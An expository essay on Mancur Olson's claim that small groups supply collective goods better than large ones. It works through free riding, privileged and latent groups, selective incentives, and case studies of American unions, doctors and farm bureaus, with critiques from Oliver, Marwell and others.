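# Do Small Groups Cooperate Better? Olson's Group-Size Thesis and the Critical-Mass Critique

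## Collective goods, free riding and why group size matters

Collective action theory studies when people who share an interest act together to serve it. One of its oldest questions is whether small groups manage this better than large ones. David Hume thought they did, and in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he gave the example of a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours who own the meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each easily learns what the other has in mind and sees that the project will stop if he fails to do his part. Hume thought a thousand owners could never do it. They would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and struggle more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

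The thousand owners face two separate problems. Planning and directing so many people is difficult even when all of them are willing. Their search for pretexts is a problem of incentives, and it would remain even if planning took no effort. Hume's remedy for both was government, because magistrates have their own reasons to see that bridges are built and harbours opened. He blamed the trouble on the human weakness of preferring what is near to what is remote. The economist Mancur Olson quotes the passage in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the book that began the modern debate, and remarks that his own argument is somewhat different. He does not say how, but one difference is clear. His argument does not require anyone to be short-sighted, since an owner who weighed the distant future perfectly would still prefer that the other 999 did the digging.

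Two later writers came closer to a general statement. In 1848, John Stuart Mill imagined workers who would all gain if everyone's working day fell from ten hours to nine. Any one of them would gain still more by working the tenth hour while the rest went home, so Mill concluded that only a law could secure the shorter day. In 1916, Vilfredo Pareto made the point abstractly, writing that everybody benefits if everybody refrains from some act, but a single person who does it anyway gains far more than he loses from the slight harm he does to the community. The political theorist Russell Hardin, who discusses both men in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, doubts that Pareto's formulation had any influence, because it appeared in a rambling four-volume work.

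Pareto also applied the idea to tariffs. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, the gainer will fight hard for it and the losers will resist weakly. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) treat this as an early version of the thesis that small groups are more effective. The example is persuasive, but the losers differ from the gainer in two ways. There are more of them, and each has a thousandth as much at stake. The example therefore doesn't show which difference makes their resistance weak.

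### The assumption that shared interests produce shared action

These were scattered remarks, and most social scientists before 1965 reasoned the other way. According to the sociologist Pamela Oliver's *Formal Models of Collective Action* (1993), they assumed that people with a common interest would naturally act on it, so only inaction needed explaining. If workers or tenants did nothing, social scientists concluded that they did not really share an interest, or that they were apathetic or unorganized. Arthur Bentley's 1908 account of politics rested on the same assumption. According to the view that grew out of it, one could predict policy by counting the people interested in an issue, weighting them by how strongly they felt and in which direction, and adding up these forces as vectors.

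Olson found the assumption in theories of labour unions, in Marxian accounts of class and in much of American political science. The casual form explained associations by an instinct for joining, which he dismissed as a label that explained nothing. A more careful form held that large associations arose in industrial societies to take over functions that families and kin groups had once performed. Both forms assumed that large and small groups differed only in scale, so a large association would emerge and attract members when people needed one, just as a small one would.

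Hardin calls it the fallacy of composition to assume that what is true of a group is true of its members. Mill's workers have a collective interest in the nine-hour day, but it does not follow that any one of them has an interest in stopping at nine hours. Olson went further, arguing that in a large group rational self-interest counts against voluntary action for the common good. He accepted that altruists might behave differently, but thought this possibility had little practical importance.

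Most of Olson's critics on group size did not appeal to altruism. Hardin modeled the problem as a many-person prisoner's dilemma in 1971, and in *Collective Action* (1982) he examined how small a subgroup could be and still profit by supplying everyone. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer questioned the theory in 1970 and, with Oran Young, turned in 1971 to leaders who organize supply for their own gain. In 1974 John Chamberlin and Martin McGuire each argued that a larger group may supply more of certain goods. The sociologists Oliver and Gerald Marwell, with Ruy Teixeira, began publishing a theory of the "critical mass" in 1985, meaning the strongly interested or well-resourced members whose contributions supply the good or start wider action. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell 1988), the paper in that series devoted to size, keeps the premise that people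 weigh what they give up against what they gain and spend limited resources carefully. In 2001 Esteban and Ray used existing models of competition between groups to work out what happens when effort becomes more burdensome the more of it a member gives and the prize is partly rival and partly nonrival.

### Collective goods and jointness of supply

Olson defines a collective good as a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once any member has it. This property is usually called nonexcludability. The group is everyone who would benefit from the good, whether or not they help provide it, so the residents of a smoggy city are a group when the good is clean air, even if they have never met. The members who help provide the good are its contributors.

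The word "feasibly" matters because excluding people may be physically possible but too expensive to be worthwhile. Whether a good is collective also depends on the group. Olson's example is a parade, which is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private good for people who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands. Economists had applied the idea mainly to things governments provide, such as defence and policing, but Olson extended it to every common purpose. A tariff, for example, is a collective good for the firms in the protected industry, even if it harms their customers.

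A different property, jointness of supply (or nonrivalness), is the degree to which more people can enjoy a good without raising its cost or reducing what others get. The standard example is a bridge, which costs the same however many people cross it. Oliver and Marwell add that defending a border costs roughly the same however many people live behind it. A good with no jointness is a rival good. Many goods fall in between, with a cost that rises less than proportionally as more people share them.

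Nonexcludability and nonrivalry often occur together, and Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure dealt with goods that have both, but each can occur without the other. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three examples. A lighthouse is nonexcludable and nonrival. Fish in the open sea are nonexcludable but rival, since a fish caught by one boat cannot be caught by another. A theatre performance is nonrival, at least until the seats run out, but the theatre can exclude anyone without a ticket. An ordinary dinner is both excludable and rival, because the cook can refuse to serve it and two people cannot eat the same portion.

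Olson's definition covers both the lighthouse and the fish, although an extra ship takes nothing from the others while an extra boat leaves them fewer fish. In a footnote he says that his definition does not require jointness, that at least one kind of good he discusses has none, and that most of the others have a good deal. Oliver and Marwell complain that he never discusses how jointness would affect his argument about size. That is a little harsh, because he does distinguish goods whose benefit expands with the group from goods whose fixed benefit the members must divide. But he does not limit his general conclusion about large groups to either kind.

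### Free riding

Free riding means enjoying a collective good without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members are tempted to free ride when three conditions hold: what a member receives depends mainly on what others contribute, a member would probably lose more by contributing than they would get back from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's.

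In a hypothetical group of ten, each $5 contribution gives every member, including the giver, a $1 benefit, for a total of $10. The table shows one member's net gain.

| Number of others who contribute | Member contributes | Member does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$4 | $0 |
| 5 | $1 | $5 |
| 9 | $5 | $9 |

In every row the member does $4 better by keeping the money. All ten can work this out, so nobody contributes and everybody ends with nothing, though each could have had $5. A member does best as the only one who doesn't pay and worst as the only one who does. This is an n-person prisoner's dilemma, the many-player form of a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher formalized in 1950. When nobody contributes, there is a free rider problem even though nobody actually free rides, because the good was never produced.

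Not every free rider problem has this form. Hume's two neighbours do not face the choice in the table, because neither can expect a drained meadow after refusing to dig. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of policing, a resident may gain by not paying where millions already support a police force, but may gain by joining a local watch where there is no force at all. Withholding is therefore the better choice only when enough others contribute.

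The table also contains an assumption about what happens as the group grows. Suppose an eleventh member joins. If the good is nonrival, each contribution still brings $1 to everyone, so the original ten face the same choice as before. If it is rival, eleven people share the $10, and a contribution returns only about 91 cents to the contributor. Oliver warns that a model produces a size effect only if its builder puts one in. Dividing each member's benefit by the number of members builds in a harmful effect, while letting the benefit depend on the raw number of contributors builds in a helpful one.

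### Four meanings of "larger groups do worse"

The claim that larger groups do worse than smaller ones can mean any of these:

1. Less given per member: the average member contributes less.
2. Less supplied in total: the group ends up with a smaller amount of the good.
3. A larger shortfall: the gap widens between the amount the group supplies and the amount that would serve its members best.
4. A lower chance of any supply: the group is more likely to end up with none of the good.

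A hypothetical example shows how individual choices can provide less of a collective good than would be best for the group. Suppose households on a dark lane can buy street lamps at $100 each. The first lamp is worth $120 to every household, the second $60, the third $30, the fourth $15 and the fifth $7.50, and one household's use of the light doesn't reduce another's. If the lane has no lamp, a household will buy one because it gains $20. No household will buy a second, which is worth only $60 to the buyer. But another lamp benefits the group as long as its combined value to all the households exceeds $100.

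| Households | Lamps bought | Lamps that would serve them best | Spending per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $100 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | $50 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | $10 |

As more households move into the lane, the average contribution falls and the shortfall grows from zero to three lamps. The total contribution and the chance of having some light do not fall, provided that one household buys a lamp without waiting for a neighbour to do so first. That may not happen, because every household would rather someone else paid.

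Unlike the lamp, a load of firewood left on common land where anyone may take it is a rival good. Suppose it costs $100 and is worth $120 to a household that burns it all. A household living alone will buy it. If two households each burn half, each gets $60 of value, so neither will buy it on its own, although together they would come out $20 ahead. The larger group does worse here in all four ways.

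Oliver and Marwell find a similar separation in power cuts. When a cut covers a wide area, a smaller share of the people affected may telephone the company, since many assume that somebody else has called. The company still receives more calls in total, and someone nearly always calls whether the area is large or small. Oliver and Marwell offer this as everyday observation and give no counts, but it is enough to show that a falling rate of contribution need not mean less action.

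Esteban and Ray report general agreement that free riding lowers individual contributions as groups grow. The dispute, they say, is over the total contribution, which can rise even while each person gives less. Olson's best-known sentence, "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", could have any of the four meanings. In the sentence just before it, he says more exactly that a larger group falls further short of the best amount and is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount.

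In another footnote, Olson imagines a case like the lane, where a good is so cheap that one member of a very small group would pay for it alone. Millions of people then join the group while the cost stays the same. He concedes that the large group would still have its small supply, but the best amount for the group would rise with every newcomer, and the original provider would have no reason to buy more. He considered the case logically possible but trivial in practice, while his critics think it is common. Even if they are right, proof that a larger group supplies more in total would not refute his claim that it falls further short of the best amount. Nor would a wide shortfall show that the larger group has less of the good than the smaller one.

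## Olson's argument that small groups succeed and large ones fail

In the first chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson starts with a single member deciding whether to pay for a collective good alone. If any member would gain even after paying the full cost, the group will probably get some of the good. If none would, the outcome depends on whether members notice and respond to one another's contributions. Group size affects both of these conditions.

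### What one member would pay for

Olson's example is a group of property owners who want a tax rebate. Let T be the level at which the group obtains the good, here the rebate per dollar of assessed property, and let C be the total cost of obtaining that level. The value to the whole group, V_g, is T multiplied by what Olson calls the group's "size", which in this case is the total assessed value of its property. If the owners hold $10 million of property and win a rebate of one cent on the dollar, V_g is $100,000. The value to one member is V_i, and that member's fraction of the group's gain is F_i = V_i/V_g. Someone with a fifth of the property has an F_i of 0.2 and receives $20,000.

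A member who pays the entire cost is left with V_i – C, or F_iV_g – C. If F_i is constant, this sum is largest at the level where a little more of the good would add exactly as much to the member's benefit as to the cost:

F_i(dV_g/dT) = dC/dT

Here dV_g/dT is the rate at which the group's benefit rises as T rises, and dC/dT is the rate at which the cost rises. The equation gives the amount that a lone member would buy, if that member bought any. Whether to buy any is a separate matter. It is worth paying only if V_i is greater than C, and dividing both by V_g gives the test:

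F_i > C/V_g

A member will buy the good alone only if their share of the group's benefit is larger than the ratio of the good's cost to that benefit. For example, if the good costs 15% of what it is worth to the group, a member will buy it alone only if they receive more than 15% of the benefit.

Start-up costs can cause one of these conditions to hold when the other does not. Olson assumes that the first unit of a collective good is nearly always expensive, either because the good comes only in large units or because the group must create an organization before it can act. A member may therefore want a moderate amount of the good based on the cost of each extra unit, but find the total cost too high.

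### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $15,000 and wins the whole $100,000 rebate. C/V_g is then 0.15, and every group in the table would gain a net $85,000.

| Owners | Largest share | Benefit to the largest owner | Largest owner's result from paying alone | Type of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal | 20% | $20,000 | +$5,000 | Privileged |
| 10 equal | 10% | $10,000 | –$5,000 | Intermediate |
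| 1,000 equal | 0.1% | $100 | –$14,900 | Latent |
| 10, one with 40% | 40% | $40,000 | +$25,000 | Privileged |

The example divides the same property among more owners, so V_g stays at $100,000. If new owners brought their own property, V_g would rise and the existing owners' rebates would stay the same. This possibility is very important to Olson's critics.

In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to supply some of it alone, so the group needs no organization or agreement. Even so, Olson claims only a "presumption" that it will get the good. Each of the five equal owners might refuse to pay, believing that one of the other four will. Olson doubts that all of them would make this mistake forever. His doubt is reasonable if the owners can try again next year, but less reassuring if the rebate has a single deadline.

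In an intermediate group, no member would supply the good alone, but members notice whether each of the others contributes. Any two of the ten equal owners could split the bill, paying $7,500 each for a benefit of $10,000, but every owner would rather be one of the eight who pay nothing. Olson asks what would happen if all ten were paying $1,500 and one stopped. The other nine would see their bills rise to about $1,667, and they might stop as well. An owner who foresees this may decide to keep paying. "He might; or he might not", Olson writes, and he compares the situation to an oligopoly, a market with so few firms that each must consider how the others will react. He thinks game theory might help but sees no general solution. He concludes only that the group cannot get the good without at least some tacit coordination.

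An owner who keeps paying nets $8,500, assuming the campaign succeeds. If he stops, he gets the full $10,000 if the others carry on and nothing if they give up. He should therefore keep paying if he thinks there is more than a 15% chance that the others would give up if he stopped. With a thousand owners, each pays $15 for a $100 rebate, so the threshold is still 15%. But one owner's withdrawal now raises everyone else's bill by only about one and a half cents. Nobody would abandon a profitable campaign over that, so an owner can stop paying without endangering his rebate.

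A thousand owners in this position form a latent group, one so large that members do not notice whether any one of them contributes. Olson is certain that such a group will not supply itself with a collective good unless something besides the good itself, such as a penalty or a private reward, induces its members to contribute. He anticipates the objection that a sensible member will contribute because the organization would fail if everybody reasoned selfishly. He replies that, by the same reasoning, every wheat farmer in a competitive market would restrict his crop to keep prices high, knowing that they would collapse if all farmers expanded. Farmers do not do this, because one farmer's extra output has no visible effect on the price and gives the others no reason to change their plans.

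Another objection is that people bring loyalties to organizations that they do not bring to markets. Olson answers with the national state, the hardest case for his theory. States can call on patriotism, often on a shared religion or language, and they provide the law and order on which all economic life depends. Yet no major state in modern history, he says, has supported itself through voluntary contributions. If even states have to collect taxes, a trade association is unlikely to survive on goodwill. The comparison is strong evidence that loyalty can seldom fund an organization by itself, but weaker evidence that it raises no money at all, which is closer to what his claim about latent groups requires.

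Whether a group is intermediate or latent depends on whether its members notice one another's contributions, not on a particular number of members. A group can influence this, for instance by publishing a list of who has paid. The economist Jerome Rothenberg pressed this point on Olson, who accepted it but knew of no group that had done much beyond improving information to make contributions more noticeable. Olson also declined to define a small group as any group that succeeds, since the theory could then never be wrong.

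### How far short a group falls

The rebate campaign is all or nothing, but many collective goods, like the street lamps on the dark lane, can be provided in larger or smaller amounts. Olson's model gives the size of the shortfall for these goods.

Suppose that T units of a good are worth V_g = 100T to the group and cost C = T², so each unit is worth 100 and costs more than the one before. The group does best where the extra benefit equals the extra cost, so 100 = 2T and T = 50. At that level the good is worth 5,000 and costs 2,500. A member who receives one-fifth of the benefit gains only 20 from each unit, and so stops where 20 = 2T, at T = 10. An eleventh unit would be worth 100 to the group and cost 21, but the member who bought it would get back only 20.

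Olson points out that five such members would buy ten units between them, not ten each, which would make 50. Each member wants the group to have ten units, and whoever buys them also supplies the other four. Because C depends on the group's total, the eleventh unit costs 21 no matter who buys it, which is more than it is worth to any one member. The group therefore stops at 10 units and gains 900, when it could have gained 2,500.

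With equal members, and with the benefit to the whole group still fixed at 100T, the result worsens as numbers rise.

| Members | Amount one member would buy | Shortfall | Net gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 900 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 475 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 49.75 |

The amount never reaches zero, because this cost function has no start-up cost and the first small amount of the good costs almost nothing. By the test F_i > C/V_g, even the group of a hundred is privileged. Now add a start-up cost of 36, so that C = 36 + T². A member who buys anything still buys the amount in the table, since the start-up cost does not change the price of an extra unit. But the total cost is higher, and a member would now buy alone only in a group of eight or fewer equal members. In a group of nine, a member's best purchase would cost about 67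 and bring a benefit of about 62. The shortfall therefore grows gradually with group size until, at a size that depends on the start-up cost, members suddenly stop buying any of the good.

Members can remove the shortfall without coercion only by sharing the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as its benefit. A member who received a fifth of the benefit and paid a fifth of the cost would compare 20 with 2T/5 and want 50 units, and every other member would also want 50. Under any other division, at least one member pays a larger share of an extra unit's cost than he receives of its benefit, and in a voluntary group that member stops contributing before the group reaches the best amount. Olson gives the example of a tenant farmer who hands over part of the crop but pays for all the fertilizer. The tenant stops buying fertilizer while another bag would still add more to the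 harvest than it costs. The landlord, who pays for the drains and buildings, underspends on them for the same reason.

### Why larger numbers make it harder

Olson identifies three effects of group size that add to one another. First, as the table shows, a lone buyer with a smaller share of the benefit stops buying sooner. Second, a small subset of a larger group is less likely to profit from paying for the good itself. Two of the ten equal property owners could pay for the rebate campaign together and still profit. Among a thousand owners, 150 would only break even, so at least 151 would have to act together to profit. Few groups of that size can rely on members keeping watch on one another, which sometimes enables an intermediate group to succeed.

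The third effect is the cost of organization, which Olson separates from the cost of the good itself. Members have to communicate, bargain over who pays what, and perhaps hire staff. Olson allows that economies of scale may lower this cost per person as the group grows. But a group needs some minimum of organization before it can obtain any of the good, and the total cost of that minimum rises with the number of members, in effect adding to the start-up cost.

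Suppose 200 of the thousand owners agree to split the $15,000. Each pays $75 for a $100 rebate, and together they gain $5,000. That $5,000 has to cover the cost of finding 200 willing owners and getting them to agree. The 200 also have a reason to keep pressing the other 800 to share the bill, which adds to the cost of bargaining. A group already organized for some other purpose avoids most of this cost, and Olson uses this to help explain why some large groups do act.

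Olson later became more confident about what small groups could achieve. In *collective action*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, Olson (2008) considers an industry with only two large firms. Each firm obviously affects the other's profits, so they have reason to bargain until they reach the best outcome for both. A person who receives a millionth of the benefit has no one to bargain with, because his decision does not change anyone else's incentives. In the 1965 book, even the smallest groups ordinarily fall short of the best outcome, since the model assumes that members act independently. The later argument assumes that they have time to negotiate and that the negotiation succeeds. These are substantial assumptions, given that the book had called the outcome of such bargaining indeterminate.

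### Unequal members and the "exploitation" of the great by the small

Ten equal owners may fail to win the rebate, but the same group would probably succeed if one owner held 40% of the property. Olson's test depends on the largest F_i in the group, and inequality raises it. Inequality also raises the amount supplied. If V_g = 100T and C = T², a member acting alone buys 50F_i units. Two equal members therefore get 25 units, two members with shares of 60% and 40% get 30, and two with shares of 90% and 10% get 45.

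The larger member pays for this improvement. In the 60–40 group he buys 30 units for 900 and receives a benefit of 1,800, for a net gain of 900. The smaller member would have wanted only 20 units and already has 30, so he buys nothing and gains 1,200, more than the larger member despite having less at stake. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He means only that benefits and sacrifices are disproportionate and intends no moral judgment.

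The larger member could threaten to stop paying. Olson thinks such threats usually fail, because the larger member benefits most from the good and so would lose most without it. The larger member also has less to gain from bargaining, since even complete success would bring only a modest contribution from the small member, while a small member who bargains well can hope for a large contribution from the larger one.

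Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to military alliances and tested it on defence spending in NATO. They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the national income. Suppose they begin by sharing the burden proportionately, so Big Atlantis supplies twice as much defence. Both enjoy the same total protection, and an additional unit costs the same in either country, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people. Big Atlantis will therefore want to supply more, or Little Atlantis less, and the burden will no longer be proportionate.

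In the simplest version of their model, Little Atlantis supplies nothing, like the 40% member above. Olson and Zeckhauser then allow for income effects. A country that has spent heavily on defence has less money left and values what remains more highly. An ally that receives protection free is in effect richer, and may spend part of that gain on more defence of its own. Little Atlantis may then contribute something, although still less than its proportionate share. The disproportion disappears if each country would spend all of any increase in income on defence, because it would then not want to cut its own effort when its ally did more. They suggest that all-out war comes close to this case. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew.

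The shortfall has no such exception, because each ally still considers only its own benefit from one more unit. A private benefit that comes with the collective one can reduce the shortfall. Portugal's troops in Angola, for example, served a national aim and may also have added to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that an alliance whose members distrust one another may have larger forces than a harmonious one, since each member keeps soldiers partly as insurance against the others.

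Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, make the conditions for exploitation precise. They prove that richer contributors give a larger share of their income than poorer ones when everybody has the same tastes, supplies the good equally efficiently and takes others' contributions as given. In one of their examples, three people have incomes of 1, 2 and 3. The poorest gives nothing, the second gives 1/3 and the richest gives 4/3. The two contributors have the same amount left to spend on themselves, because the richest gives all of their extra income to the collective good.

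The pattern reverses if the poorest person cares most about the good and the richest cares least. In that example, the poorest person contributes two-fifths, the middle person one-fifth and the richest nothing. Wealth by itself is therefore an unreliable guide to who will contribute, which refutes the idea that the rich always subsidize the poor. It does not refute Olson's own version, because he defines the largest member as the one who would provide the most of the good if left alone, and in this example the richest person would provide the least.

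### Inclusive and exclusive goods

When Olson drops the assumption that a group's membership is fixed, he finds that some groups try to recruit members while others try to keep people out. Firms selling in a market would like their rivals to disappear, but lobbies and political movements generally welcome new members.

Olson explains the difference by the kind of good each group seeks. A high price is a collective good for all the firms in an industry. But customers will buy only so many units at that price, so when one firm sells more, the others sell less. He calls this an exclusive good, meaning a collective good whose benefit is fixed and must be divided. An inclusive good has a benefit that grows with the group, so newcomers take little or nothing from the existing members. It need not be perfectly nonrival, because a group will still welcome newcomers who cause some crowding as long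 as their dues cover the loss.

Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive depends on its aim, not on who belongs to it. The same firms form an exclusive group when they restrict output to raise prices and an inclusive one when they lobby for lower taxes. Olson thinks this explains why labour unions appeal to the solidarity of all workers but also use apprenticeship rules to limit entry to particular trades. Social prestige can be exclusive as well. If a society's top 400 became its top 4,000, the original members would lose much of their prestige.

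Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to succeed is consistent with inclusive groups welcoming new members. A lobby wants more people to pay dues, but that does not give anyone a reason to pay them.

Exclusive goods pose an extra difficulty. Assuming for simplicity that production is costless, Olson shows that a firm acting alone will hold back output only if its share of the market is at least as large as the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a quarter, the firm needs a quarter of the market. Among a thousand equal firms, none would hold back output unless the elasticity were a thousandth or less. This is the same test as before, and it matches Augustin Cournot's much older theory of competition among a few firms.

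Smaller firms can raise the price only if nearly all of them agree to sell less. Imagine ten firms that each sell 100 units at $10, again with no production costs. If they cut total sales from 1,000 units to 800, the price rises to $15 and each firm's revenue goes from $1,000 to $1,200. But if one firm refuses to join and expands to 300 units, the other nine must limit their combined sales to 500 units to keep the price at $15. Each of the nine then earns about $833, less than the $1,000 it earned without the agreement. In the rebate campaign, by contrast, an owner who refuses to pay still collects his own share but does not reduce the shares of those who pay.

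Olson adds that the agreement may survive if the uncooperative firm's costs rise steeply as it expands, because it then cannot take the whole market, although whatever it gains still comes from the others. Without that limit, any firm can become a holdout, refusing to cooperate until the others offer better terms. If the ten firms stand to gain $2,000 between them and all ten are indispensable, the last to sign could demand $1,900 and still leave the rest slightly better off. Every firm can see this, and if several try it, the group may never reach an agreement. The firms in an exclusive group therefore want as few members as possible but need every member to cooperate.

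Holdouts matter less for an inclusive good, since a group can normally go ahead without some of its members, but they become a problem again if the group requires unanimity. A friendly critic suggested to Olson that a large organization could ask its members for pledges and threaten to close unless all or nearly all of them agreed to pay. Olson replied that a member who expects the others to pledge enough has no reason to add his own. His pledge would matter if the organization required everyone's, but then any one member could block the scheme and demand a bribe for his consent.

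## Olson's explanation of large organizations: selective incentives

If members of latent groups have no reason to contribute, large organizations that serve common interests should be rare. Yet when Olson wrote, American labour unions had millions of members, the American Farm Bureau Federation had more than a million and a half, and the American Medical Association was strong enough to block a hospital programme that Denver's city council wanted. He explains these organizations by the other benefits they give their members, or the penalties they can impose on them.

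### Rewards and penalties for individuals

A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that individuals receive depending on whether they contribute. Positive selective incentives include cheap insurance or a technical journal that only members receive. Negative ones include fines, the loss of a job and violence on a picket line. Olson later compared selective incentives to the taxes that governments use to pay for public goods.

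By Olson's definition, a selective incentive must matter more to a member than that member's share of the cost. The thousand property owners, for example, could each win a $100 rebate if all of them paid $15. An association could persuade an owner to pay by giving contributors something worth $20 to them or by fining non-contributors $20. A $10 gift or fine would fail because the owner would still be $5 better off keeping the $15.

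By this definition, a selective incentive will always move a rational member, so evidence is needed only to show that large, lasting organizations have such incentives. That claim would be irrefutable if every conceivable motive counted as a selective incentive. Guilt, for instance, could count because it troubles only those who fail to contribute. Olson accepts this in principle but refuses to use moral motives to explain any of his cases. He argues that nobody can prove what moved a particular person and that the cases can be explained without moral motives.

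### Lobbying as a by-product

An organization that only lobbies for a large group has nothing to withhold from people who don't pay, and a democracy would be unlikely to let it force people to join. Olson therefore argues that the lobbies of large economic groups are by-products of organizations that people join for some other reason, or because they have to. Members' dues then pay for the lobbying.

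Suppose the thousand owners form an association that publishes a guide to property law. A copy costs $20 to produce and is worth $50 to each owner. The association gives it only to members and charges them $35, of which $20 covers the guide and $15 goes to the rebate campaign. Joining leaves an owner $15 better off even if the campaign fails, so all thousand join and the association raises the $15,000 it needs. The scheme works because the guide is worth $30 more to each owner than it costs to produce, and the association adds only $15 to the price for the campaign.

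Even an owner who thinks the campaign is foolish gains by joining, so membership is a poor measure of political support. Olson suggests that this is why some lobbies can take positions their own members dislike.

Olson limits the by-product theory to large groups, because members of a small group may find it worthwhile to pay for a lobby directly. He thinks this explains the strength of business, since many industries contain only a few firms. In a congressional index of lobbying organizations from the late 1940s, 825 out of 1,247 represented business.

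### Compulsory union membership

American unions began as small local bodies in trades such as building, printing and shoemaking, and only much later organized the great steel and car plants. Olson thinks group size helps explain this history. A few workers who know one another can start a union without compulsion. Once it exists, its members can refuse to work alongside non-members, and the union can make membership compulsory and expand. Compulsion is nearly as old as American unions. In 1805, New York's shoemakers forbade members to work for anyone who employed non-members. By the early 1960s, about 95% of unionized workers worked under arrangements that usually made it impossible or very difficult to stay out of the union.

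Strikes show why unions want such power. A worker who crosses the picket line keeps earning while the strikers earn nothing, and still receives any raise they win. Olson thinks the temptation to cross, more than ideology, explains why early American strikes were so violent.

He also points to the timing of union growth. Membership rose from 447,000 in 1897 to 2,072,000 in 1904, while reported strikes for union recognition rose from 140 to 748 a year. Membership jumped by 55% in 1937, two years after the Wagner Act required employers to bargain with any union that won a majority vote and expressly allowed the closed shop, in which an employer hires only union members. Olson calls this pattern suggestive rather than conclusive. He admits that some readers might think growing membership led to more strikes over compulsory membership, rather than the other way round. Jobs were also plentiful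 in the main periods of growth, which strengthened the unions' bargaining position with or without compulsory membership.

Olson's best evidence is that workers voted for compulsory union membership but rarely attended union meetings. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed a union shop, where everyone hired must join the union, only if a majority of all eligible workers approved it in a secret ballot. The law's sponsors apparently expected many workers to refuse. In the first four months, unions won 660 of 664 ballots, and more than 90% of the employees voted in favour. Yet researchers who studied union locals often found fewer than 5% of members at meetings. In one district of the machinists' union, only 29% of members were satisfied with attendance. The researchers who surveyed them thought the members inconsistent, since they could have solved the problem by turning up.

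Olson considers it perfectly consistent for workers to skip union meetings but vote for a union shop. Going to a meeting takes up an evening and changes almost nothing, while voting takes almost no effort and, if the proposal passes, makes everyone else pay dues too. Taxpayers behave similarly when they vote for higher taxes and then pay as little as the law allows. The contrast is good evidence that workers who stay away from meetings may still value the union. It doesn't explain why they vote, since one ballot is as unlikely to matter as one more person at a meeting. Olson answers that the effort of voting is too small for most people to notice.

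### Doctors and farmers

The American Medical Association had some power to coerce, because a doctor at odds with it could lose hospital privileges and referrals. Olson gives more weight to the benefits it offered members. Members of local medical societies could count on colleagues to testify for them in malpractice suits, while non-members often found those colleagues testifying for the patient. Non-members also paid more for insurance. The association ran educational conventions and published a journal that reached 89% of the doctors in a Michigan survey.

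Olson compares doctors with university teachers, whose journals and conferences belong to separate learned societies. The American Association of University Professors therefore had little to offer except representation. It had 66,645 members in 1965 and far less political power than the doctors. The comparison is suggestive, but the professions also differ in other ways, including how much money their members stand to gain or lose from legislation.

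The Farm Bureau provides a better test, because its selective incentives changed while its lobbying continued. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 helped pay for county agents, who taught farmers improved methods, and many states would fund an agent only where farmers had formed an association. These associations became the county farm bureaus. Agents helped bureau members first, and other farmers last or not at all. The bureaus formed a national federation in 1919, which had 466,000 members by 1921.

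Critics objected to a publicly subsidized pressure group, and a new agreement restricted what county agents could do for the bureaus. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the Farm Bureau was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Membership began to recover that year, when county agents took charge of the New Deal's farm payments. It grew to 444,000 in 1940 and 1,275,000 in 1947 as state bureaus set up cooperatives and insurance companies. Many of these businesses limited their sales or dividends to members, and a farmer could lose far more in dividends by staying out than he would save in dues.

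Farm incomes also fell sharply before 1933 and recovered afterwards, which could explain part of this pattern. Comparing Illinois, which pioneered the members-only businesses, with neighbouring Iowa helps separate the explanations. Farmers in both states went through the same slump, but the Illinois farm bureau went from having a tenth fewer members than Iowa's in 1925 to having twice as many by 1933.

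Olson writes that if the National Farmers Organization ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, its success would tend to refute his theory. The organization was recruiting farmers without offering them insurance or other business services, and it wanted them to withhold crops from the market to raise prices. All its attempts had failed by the time his book appeared.

### Federations of small groups

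Olson doubts that social pressure works in a large group as it can among friends and colleagues, who can shame a person who lets them down. Nobody can know all the other members, and snubbing one free rider would achieve little. For example, a farmer who grows a record crop helps push down the price every other farmer receives, yet his neighbours usually admire him for it.

A large group can still use social pressure if it consists of many small groups. Olson calls this a federal group. The central organization offers each small group help it could withhold, such as expert staff or money from a strike fund. To keep that help, the small group collects contributions from its members, who know one another and notice who hasn't paid.

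The method depends on the local groups staying small. By the 1960s many union locals had more than a thousand members, and Olson thought that most unions could no longer draw much strength from friendship.

### When rewards work and when punishments work

For Olson, a reward and a punishment work equally well as long as each outweighs the member's share of the cost. *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) examines what they cost the people who provide them. An organizer has to reward everyone who contributes but has to punish only those who don't. Suppose a group has 100 members and each reward or punishment costs the organizer $20. If everyone contributes, rewards cost $2,000 and punishments cost nothing.

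| Members who contribute | Cost of rewarding them | Cost of punishing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $1,900 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 95 | $1,900 | $100 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $0 |

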